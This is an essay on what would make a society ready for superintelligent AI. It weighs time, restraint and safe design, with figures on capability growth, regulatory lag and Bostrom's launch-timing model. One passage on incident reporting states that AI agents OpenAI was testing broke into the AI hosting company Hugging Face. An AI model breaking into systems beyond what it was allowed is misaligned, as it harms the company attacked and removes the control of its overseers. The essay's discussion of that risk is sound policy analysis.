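# What Would Make a Society Ready for Superintelligent AI

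## What it means for a society to be ready

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans, and large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build one. Whether society is ready for such a system is a question in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and the public should steer AI. People who expect superintelligence soon often think society is not ready. They disagree about whether readiness requires more years for institutions to adapt, rules that hold development back until it meets set conditions, or a different way of designing the systems.

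Some of the people who say society is not ready work, or used to work, for AI companies. Miles Brundage was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and Brundage's job was to tell OpenAI's executives and board how prepared they were for it. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in October 2024, after more than six years, so that he could work with fewer constraints. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its day) was ready, including OpenAI, and that "the world is also not ready". He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

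Two years later, Alexandr Wang, who is still building the technology, gave a similar warning. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and runs its Superintelligence Labs. In an essay posted on X on 22 November 2026, he wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes long extracts from the essay. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) paraphrases him as describing an era for which humans are not prepared, but the passages the press quoted directly are more about control. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then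 do the next round of research.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Wang took this as a sign that AI is no longer limited by raw intelligence, and that the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing and experimentation". He also held, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis. If so, models can soon automate AI research, and progress in medicine, weapons and the economy could become too fast for anyone to follow.

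The step from mathematics to AI research is the doubtful one. Alpöge's proof came as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* compares that checker to a referee. Most questions in AI research can't be checked this way and need experiments, and experimentation is on Wang's own list of gaps. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives more direct evidence about AI research. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes its warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. However, this is a company's statement about itself, in a document meant to warn investors of risks.

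Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, complained instead that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it. Wang's follow-up post the next day answered this in small part. He insisted that "this path is not inevitable", said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and endorsed a call for all labs to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

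The claim is older than any of these systems. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon far exceeds human intellect. He compared humanity facing that prospect to "small children playing with a bomb", a line that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* also quotes. In the version of the passage on the quotation site Quotewise, Bostrom goes on to say that we are "not ready now and will not be ready for a long time".

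### Fixing the terms

People use "superintelligence" so loosely that they disagree about whether it exists. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Musk announced on the day of Wang's essay that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, wrote that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that no one has agreed on a technical threshold. If the word means better than the best humans and organisations at nearly all cognitive work, Musk was premature, because one proof, however astonishing, is a result in one field.

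AI in late 2026 is very strong and very uneven. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof within about a day. But Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. According to Outlook India, no AI system has yet developed its own successor without human involvement.

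Alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its designers or users intend, or what is right by human standards. These two aims can conflict. For example, a system that carries out a cruel order does what its user intends but acts wrongly by most human standards.

### Ready for which system, when, and who

Brundage defined "ready for AGI" in passing as, roughly, being able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" AI systems as they grow more capable. Put slightly more tightly, a society is ready for a given AI system if, when the system arrives, the society could develop, deploy and govern it safely, securely and to general benefit. These are separate requirements. A developer that trains a well-behaved model and then lets a thief copy it has been safe but not secure. If the model is safe and secure but only the rich can afford it, the general benefit is missing.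 Brundage worried about this in 2024, when he expected the gap between free and paid AI to grow and wrote of "cognitive haves and have-nots".

Brundage also distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time. A student who would fail a June exam if they took it in October may still be on track to pass. He thought that whether OpenAI and the world were on track depended on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and still-unknown facts about AI capabilities and the difficulty of making them safe. His judgement that they were not ready therefore did not rule out a good outcome. The two judgements converge as the arrival date approaches. If superintelligence is one year away, a society that lacks something that takes three years to build is neither ready nor on track.

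Readiness is different from safety, from having a preparedness plan, and from what national "AI readiness" rankings measure. Safety concerns whether a system, or the people using it, cause serious harm. A society can be safe without being ready, because nobody has built anything dangerous yet. A preparedness plan is a document in which a developer or a government states what it will do when AI systems reach given levels of danger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one, and it is the source of the definition that the company says it may soon meet. A company could follow such a plan exactly in a country where no regulator is able to check. Published rankings of national "AI readiness" mostly measure how well placed a country is to adopt AI, based on factors such as its digital infrastructure or the skills of its workforce. A country might score well because its ministries and hospitals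 already run on AI, but that reliance might also leave it more exposed if the systems fail.

Under this definition, we can judge whether a society is ready only after specifying the AI system, its arrival date and the population. Brundage disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single line to cross, and his team was working on a scale of levels instead. A society may cope with a model that writes software but not with one that runs a laboratory. The arrival date is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and added that they might not. As for the population, Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. He also complained that proposals for sharing computing power neglected the developing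 world.

A small example from early December 2026 fills in all three blanks. US security agencies and eight technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand attack by quantum computers, after what Mowshowitz describes as recent cryptographic and cybersecurity advances. If a bank has switched and a hospital on the same street has not, only the bank is ready that day for an attacker who can break the old encryption. Switching does not make the bank any more ready for a superintelligence.

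### Time, restraint and design

The case for more time, or for letting society "catch its breath", as Fithian put it, is that institutions learn slowly. Courts need cases to rule on, and regulators need staff who understand the technology, which takes years of training. Faster AI progress doesn't speed this up. New capabilities also tend to reach a few actors before they spread, and everyone else can use that interval, called the adaptation buffer, to strengthen their defences. A slower pace lengthens the buffer and gives institutions more practice while AI systems are still weak enough that mistakes can be corrected.

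Advocates of restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on developing or deploying more capable AI, reply that competitors will spend the extra years racing. Brundage explained that each developer suspects its rivals will cut corners on safety and cannot verify otherwise, so each has a reason to cut corners too. A rule that binds everyone might break this cycle where good intentions do not. The rule could be a conditional ban, which states what must be true before it is lifted. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for such a ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent systems. It would also pause other advanced development until federal safety regulations exist and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

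The design answer starts from Wang's doubt that humans could control something a thousand times more capable than they are. Laws, regulators and treaties act on a system from outside. If outside control must fail above some level of capability, the outcome then depends on what the system itself is like. The remedy is to make the system safe by design, so that its structure, and not only its training or supervision, rules out certain dangerous behaviour (Jakub Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind" is part of this debate). Even a mediocre government could live with a superintelligence built this way, while an excellent one might not survive a superintelligence that wasn't.

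Fithian's proposal shows that people can choose more than one of these. He wanted an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the halt international. This is restraint, and its purpose was to give society time.

### Three imagined cases

Time makes a society readier for superintelligence only if people learn or prepare during it. If legislatures passed no laws for fifty years, nobody studied alignment, and the courts, schools and tax systems of 2076 were those of 2026, society would be no readier than when it began. In practice, people who lived with weaker AI for fifty years would probably learn from it whether they meant to or not, but the years would then matter because learning takes years. Bostrom's image of the children obscures this, because children grow up by getting older, more or less whatever anyone does, and it is far from obvious that societies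 do.

A perfect worldwide ban under which no one did any research would prevent harm from dangerous systems while it lasted, but people would know as little about alignment when it ended as when it began. They might even be worse off because of overhang, the unused computing power and methods that build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Someone who wants a permanent ban can consistently reply that a society without superintelligence does not need to be ready for it. But that society would give up whatever good the technology would have done, and the technology's supporters hope it would cure diseases and end scarcity. Supporters of a conditional ban cannot give the same reply. If their conditions for ending the ban include knowledge that only research can supply, and no one does that research, their ban will be permanent too.

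In the last case, a provably obedient system arrives tomorrow, and mathematicians have checked the proof that it always does what its owner tells it. The proof would show that the system's behaviour matches its instructions, but would leave open what those instructions are. The Riemann proof has a similar limit. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certify both the statement and the proof. Software can establish that the proof proves the statement in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. For the obedient superintelligence, nobody has settled who gives the instructions. The owner might be one company or one government. "The risk isn't the software," wrote Prescod-Weinstein, who feared the people who control it. Society is also unready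 for changes to work. Brundage thought that humanity should eventually drop the obligation to work for a living, but that it was unprepared for this "politically, culturally, or otherwise".

Mowshowitz thinks bad owners are only part of the problem. Many people in the industry, including Wang, say they oppose a "handover" of society to AI. But Mowshowitz argues that strong forces would push towards one, and that once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way. Opposing a handover is not a plan, and he sees no sense in building a superintelligence if no one has a good plan even for an aligned one.

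A defender of the design answer can propose that the obedient system work out the plan. This is called deferral, which means leaving a problem to be solved later with the help of aligned superintelligence. The proposal is serious, since such a system would presumably be better than any commission at drafting constitutions and tax codes. But it assumes that whoever gives the orders will ask for a plan in the general interest and accept the result. Whether that happens depends on the owner and the surrounding institutions, which the proof of obedience does not cover.

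### What "mainly" can mean

The three cases show that neither time, restraint nor obedient design is enough on its own to make a society ready. This does not rule out the view that readiness is mainly a matter of design, because someone who holds that view is unlikely to mean that nothing else is required.

Calling design the main thing is more useful if it means that extra effort on design would do the most good, given where things stand. In that sense, the main thing can change from year to year, and it depends on how the conditions combine. People who call design the main thing might instead mean that it is necessary, but several things can be necessary at once, as fuel and wheels are for a car, so being necessary doesn't make any one of them the main thing. Restraint may not be necessary at all if progress turns out to be slow on its own.

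Suppose that a good outcome needs three independent conditions, whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The chance that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243.

Raising the weakest condition from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the product to 0.486, while raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1.0 brings it only to 0.27, a gain of one ninth. Even perfecting both of the strong conditions raises it only to 0.3, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. People who accept this weakest-link reading of readiness can still disagree about which link is weakest, and therefore about which condition to improve. Someone who thinks that engineers have nearly solved design and that politics is hopeless will assign the 0.3 to restraint, and someone with the opposite view will assign it to design.

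The advice to improve the weakest condition can also be wrong if doing so is too expensive. Near the starting values, raising the weakest condition by one percentage point adds 0.0081 to the product, while raising a strong condition by one point adds 0.0027. The weakest condition is therefore the better target only if raising it by a point costs less than three times as much as raising a strong one.

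The example's least realistic assumption is that the conditions are independent. A pause gives researchers time to work on design and a race takes that time away, so the conditions are likely to succeed or fail together to some extent. With the same three probabilities, the chance that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0.1, if no two ever fail together, to 0.3, if the more likely conditions hold whenever the least likely one does.

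On the additive reading, strength in one condition makes up for weakness in another. The simplest version scores readiness by the average, here 0.7. A point gained in any condition is worth the same, so the sensible policy is to improve whichever condition is easiest to raise. A more extreme view treats the conditions as backups for one another, so that any one is enough. Disaster then requires all three to fail, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007. The average in the table is a score, while the other two rows give probabilities.

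| How the conditions combine | At 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 | Weakest at 0.6 instead | One strong condition at 1.0 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold (product) | 0.243 | 0.486 | 0.270 |
| Each makes up for the others (average) | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.733 |
| Any one is enough | 0.993 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

If a good outcome means superintelligence put to general benefit, the imagined cases favour the product over the average. Fifty idle years would score a third on an average and zero on a product, and zero seems closer to the truth. If a good outcome means only that no catastrophe happens, the conditions can partly substitute for one another. A ban that holds will prevent disaster from a system whose design nobody understands. Brundage similarly suggests that beneficial uses of AI could make society resilient to more powerful systems, leaving a greater margin for error elsewhere. People who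 disagree about whether restraint or design matters more may therefore have different good outcomes in mind, and could still disagree even if they agreed on every probability. Time fits awkwardly into all of these formulas, because an additional year improves the outcome only if somebody uses it to improve one of the other conditions.

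## Does the passing of time make a society ready?

People who ask for more time before superintelligence arrives usually rely on four premises:

1. Institutions learn at a pace set by human deliberation, elections, court cases and the training of staff.
2. AI capability now grows faster than that.
3. This gap is what makes society unready.
4. More years would narrow the gap.

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, made a similar argument in Mint in late 2026. He listed workable ideas for protecting employees, such as taxing companies' use of AI and giving credits for staff training, and noted that few governments have adopted any. He concluded that society is not ready for a large-scale rollout of AI. He thought that if fewer data centres were built, regulation could catch up, and AI companies' founders would no longer be the only people deciding how much risk the world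 should run.

The fourth premise is ambiguous. If AI and institutions both continue at their present speeds, the second premise implies that the gap between them widens every year. Extra time helps only if it comes before a given capability arrives, so either AI has to slow down or institutions have to speed up. The passing of time alone doesn't bring about either change, and anyone who says "we need more time" is asking for one of them.

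### Cultural lag, pacing and the Collingridge dilemma

The worry is a century old. In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the period after one part of a culture, usually its technology, has changed but before the laws and customs that depend on it have adapted. One of his examples was workers' compensation. By about 1870, factory machines were injuring large numbers of American workers, but an injured worker still had to sue the employer and prove fault, a rule suited to small workshops with hand tools. States did not begin passing lasting compensation laws until around 1910.

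Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for law falling further behind technology because technology speeds up while lawmaking doesn't. In 1986, for example, the US Congress let investigators obtain emails stored for more than 180 days without a judge's warrant. Storage was expensive then, and few people left mail on a server that long. Within twenty years, free webmail had made it normal to keep everything. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for the older emails too, but Congress left the 180-day rule in the statute.

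David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that people can easily change a technology early on, but can't yet foresee what will go wrong with it. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the country understood congestion and exhaust fumes, it had built its suburbs around cars. The Collingridge dilemma complicates the case for taking more time, because people lose control of a technology while they wait to understand it.

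Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could "produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed". Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that the species had come through similar tests before, after varying amounts of trouble. Nielsen finds this reassuring enough that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. But he worries that superintelligence might speed up the arrival of new problems, which would make the past record a poor guide.

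### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse try to estimate how fast the problems might arrive. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. On current trends, the efficiency with which companies run AI models improves about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI "researchers" of a given skill could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about thirteen times larger by the end.

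To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

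If every process sped up equally, history would run faster and end in the same place. The danger comes when technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning do not, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. They illustrate the same mismatch by imagining that technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, roughly a tenth of normal waking time. Official schedules are also hard to compress. In 2020, a key US meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

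Faster technological change would also make it harder to fix problems after a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a hotline. If technology had moved ten times faster while diplomats worked at the same speed, almost seven years' worth of new weapons would have arrived before they reached that agreement.

The argument is weakest in its step from research effort to progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that abundant AI labour would help most in fields that run on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and much less in drug development, where experiments are slow. Events in 2026 fit their prediction about mathematics. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, put the average budget at three hours of heavy computing per question.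 These results are little evidence about progress in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as those that require growing cells. Rajan observed that his bank still lacked a chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer.

### Whether slow adoption already supplies the time

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the bank typical. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and diffusion, the social process by which use spreads. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms. Someone trains a better language model, someone else turns it into a legal research tool, and then someone has to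 persuade the firms to use it.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

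Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The gains came after nearly 40 years, once owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they trained and hired workers. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference that July, Narayanan said that the equivalent adaptation to AI takes decades and had not really started, even in software engineering. If he is right, society still has most of the time it needs to adapt, and nobody has to arrange a delay.

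Figures from 2026 show AI capability growing fast while adoption is slow. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled every 196 days (about seven months) over the full series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months on a stricter version of the measure requiring 80 per cent success. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

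METR can't yet settle whether it has, because its measurements are lagging too. It considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may force it to measure some models late or not at all.

Adoption is growing more slowly than capability by any measure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI, based on the same Census Bureau question, had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate the share would take about 28 months to double, while a capability that doubles every four months would grow 128-fold in the same period. The Census figure also includes firms that use AI only once a fortnight. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an earlier survey in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024,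 but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Both sides can cite these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as a cushion, because a technology that few firms have absorbed can't yet have upended the economy. Someone who thinks society is unready sees the same firms falling behind. Which reading is right depends on how a harm reaches people. Employers must reorganise their work before AI can cause mass unemployment, so slow adoption gives society more time to prepare for it. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay, that a cyberattacker need not wait for any organisation to adopt anything, and that the models open to the public trail the best ones by a few months at most. The school or hospital under attack still has to adopt better defences, so slow adoption makes this kind of harm worse.

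The speed limits also apply less to research inside AI companies, because a developer can automate its own research without having to persuade anyone else. Narayanan grants that his framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, though he is not very worried about one and doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument about jobs may well hold even after such a discontinuity, but it is much less reassuring about what a company does with a far more capable model before anyone outside has used it.

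### The lag in numbers

Suppose that a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and that a rule takes *T* months to write. By the time the rule applies, the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

If a rule takes three years and the measure doubles every four months, the measure will be 512 times larger by the time the rule is in place, because 36 months contain nine doublings. The last row of the table uses the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, 64 months later, in August 2026.

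| Time from proposal to force | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 3 years | 512 | 35 | 8 |
| 5 years 4 months (EU AI Act) | 65,536 | 565 | 40 |

For the Act, 565 is the fairest figure because METR's doubling time over the whole series is close to seven months. The factor depends only on the ratio of *T* to *d*, so making laws twice as fast has the same effect as halving the speed of AI progress. Holding capability still for one of the three years would cut the factor from 512 to 64 if drafting continued during that year. If drafting stopped too, the factor would still be 512.

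These factors measure task length, and nobody has shown that danger or disruption grows in proportion to it. How badly a rule ages also depends on how it is written. A duty to report serious incidents still applies as models get stronger, but a numerical threshold becomes outdated. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which Lawfare noted was more than anyone had used at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to about a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match the performance the threshold was aimed at with a twenty-seventh of the computation, about 4 × 10^24 operations, without having to report it.

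Slowness even helped the AI Act in one respect. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the institutions were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add one. If the original draft had passed within a year, the law would have lacked a chapter on the most important systems. As in Collingridge's dilemma, faster lawmaking shortens the lag but commits people earlier, when they know less.

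### What people did with forty-five months

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months, and they didn't. By December 2026, 45 months had passed, more than seven times the length of the proposed pause, though capability was still growing. That period is a rough natural experiment on whether people use time when they have it.

| Date | What came into being | What it lacks |
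|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order with reporting duties for the largest models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | It tests models but has no power to block one |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Enforcement over general-purpose models had to wait two more years |
| September 2025 | California's law on frontier developers, SB 53 | It binds only the largest developers |
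| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | It takes effect only in January 2027 |
| Late 2026 | Outside evaluators embedded at OpenAI | They are there because the company allows it |
| October 2026 | A federal taskforce under a new "AI czar", Jay Clayton | It is too young to have a record |

In March 2023, no government had a body devoted to testing frontier models, and no major jurisdiction had a law written for the companies that train them. People did use the time since then, but most of what they built is for observing, testing or requesting reports, and little of it can stop anyone. The embedded evaluators, whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded", are the closest thing on the list to an audit from inside.

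In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that by May 2026 they had yet to see concrete US federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people who call AI normal and people who call it abnormal agree on these measures. On coordinating against cyber risks, they could point to a letter from some members of Congress. This record is hard to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides on the World Bank's website, where his answer on catastrophic risk is "We have work to do but we're on track," because a society is on track only if someone is doing the work. Mowshowitz reported that in December 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was still setting out what AI legislation should contain.

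Laws on reporting AI incidents can still leave gaps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, warns that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The EU's reporting duty looks stronger, and European regulators may share what they learn with American ones. But LawAI finds important limits in that duty too, and thinks similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators read the Act with its purpose firmly in mind. It cites two more cases that came to light later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

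There is no comparison case to show what legislators would have done in forty-five calm months. They might have done more with a stable target to regulate, or less without ChatGPT and the incidents that followed, which gave them their reasons to act. But the record is evidence against the simple version of the fourth premise, that institutions catch up if left alone for long enough. The United States had a reporting duty for its largest models after seven months, but no longer had it after twenty-two.

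### What waiting can and cannot do

The case of the fifty idle years raises the objection that if only the work counts, people should ask for more work and not for more time. This is right about much of the work but not all of it. Money can replace time when people can do tasks in parallel. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to attack the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids to find their weaknesses, and want better screening of orders for synthetic biology. A government that paid for enough teams could do much of this within a year. Other work has to happen in sequence, and money can't replace the years it takes. A court can't set a precedent until somebody has suffered a harm, sued, lost and appealed, and voters can't judge a policy before it has had effects. Many of the gaps that remained in 2026 were in work that could be done in parallel, and people left them open for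 lack of money or will.

Another objection is that people adapt to a technology by using it, so they learn little from years of waiting without it. History supports this view. Epic's sepsis tool failed in hospitals but not in the company's tests. Regulators tightened the curbs on automated trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected anyone to have. Another year of deliberation would not have revealed these problems, which is part of the case for releasing AI gradually.

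But a society can learn from a mistake only if it survives and has time to respond before the next one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutional trial and error to be too slow for an accelerated decade. Practice with weak systems also helps only as far as its lessons apply to strong ones. A hospital that has learned to check an AI's diagnoses is better prepared for the next diagnostic tool, but probably not much better prepared for a system that can deceive the person checking. Exposure therefore makes society readier for systems like those it has already used. It helps prepare society for superintelligence more by supporting staffed regulators, working reporting channels and a habit of checking than by showing how such a system would behave.

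Waiting can also do damage, because institutions decay without upkeep. A government that waits until it knows which rule is right may by then have nobody left who can enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the US government's weakness on decades of accumulated veto points and procedure, which in their account made the state worse at the ordinary policymaking that readiness needs. LawAI's *Radical Optionality*, which argues for keeping many policy options open under uncertainty, likewise warns that deep disagreement about AI's future makes delay tempting and that delay has its own risks.

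The means to build AI also spread over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $410,000 in five years, at constant hardware prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains over the coming decade, with efficiency roughly doubling each year, which would still bring the cost down to about $3 million. A society that halts its largest projects for five years but lets research on methods continue might end up with hundreds of organisations able to do what only a handful can do now, and it would need to be ready for all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo restrictions on access, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had strengthened defences in the meantime.

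How much this counts against waiting depends on which work stops. A halt on research into algorithms as well as on large training runs would slow the spread, but it would be far harder to enforce, because researchers can work on algorithms with small computers. It might also stop some research that would make the systems safer. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the added preparation outweighs the erosion and spread, a balance that Bostrom has tried to model.

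## How long it would pay to wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease can have a bypass operation, which might kill them that day, or put it off and face a small risk of a fatal heart attack every day. The best date depends on how fast the disease is advancing and whether a better surgeon is likely to turn up. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, everyone now alive will die within decades, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The comparison with Russian roulette, which some opponents of building it prefer, leaves out the danger of waiting, because a person who refuses to play is safe.

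The patients in this comparison are people already alive, because Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. On an impersonal view, people who might live later count too, so extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom left the impersonal analysis to future work that "might never get done".

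### Now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would rejuvenate people, so that everyone died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now. About 0.07 per cent of them die each year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

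(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom told critics online that it could be highly misleading to conclude from this that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The calculation covers only life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It treats 40 certain years of life as worth no more than a one-in-35 chance of 1,400 years, a bet few people would take. It also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

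### When to stop waiting

Let *m*0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*1 the rate after a successful launch. With the figures above, *m*0 is 1/40, or 0.025, and *m*1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. Let *p* be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research makes *p* fall at a continuous rate *k*. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to *k* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

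Now consider waiting a little longer. For each year of delay, at the current rates, a living person gains one year of ordinary life. The risk also falls by *kp*, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/*m*1 years, the length of life that a successful launch would bring. Against this, the person has a chance *m*0 of dying before the launch, which would forfeit an expected (1 − *p*)/*m*1 years. Waiting therefore pays as long as

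1 + *kp*/*m*1 > *m*0(1 − *p*)/*m*1.

Multiplying by *m*1 and collecting the terms in *p* gives the launch rule. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*0 − *m*1)/(*m*0 + *k*).

If the risk starts at *p*0, it takes (1/*k*) ln(*p*0/*p*\*) years to fall to *p*\*. Substituting for *p*\* gives (1/*k*) ln[*p*0(*m*0 + *k*)/(*m*0 − *m*1)], which is the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A, except that he writes *r* for *k*. If the risk is already below *p*\*, the best wait is zero.

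The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50 per cent. Launching at once would give an expected 700 years of life, half of 1,400.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Best wait | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 700 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 774 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 years |
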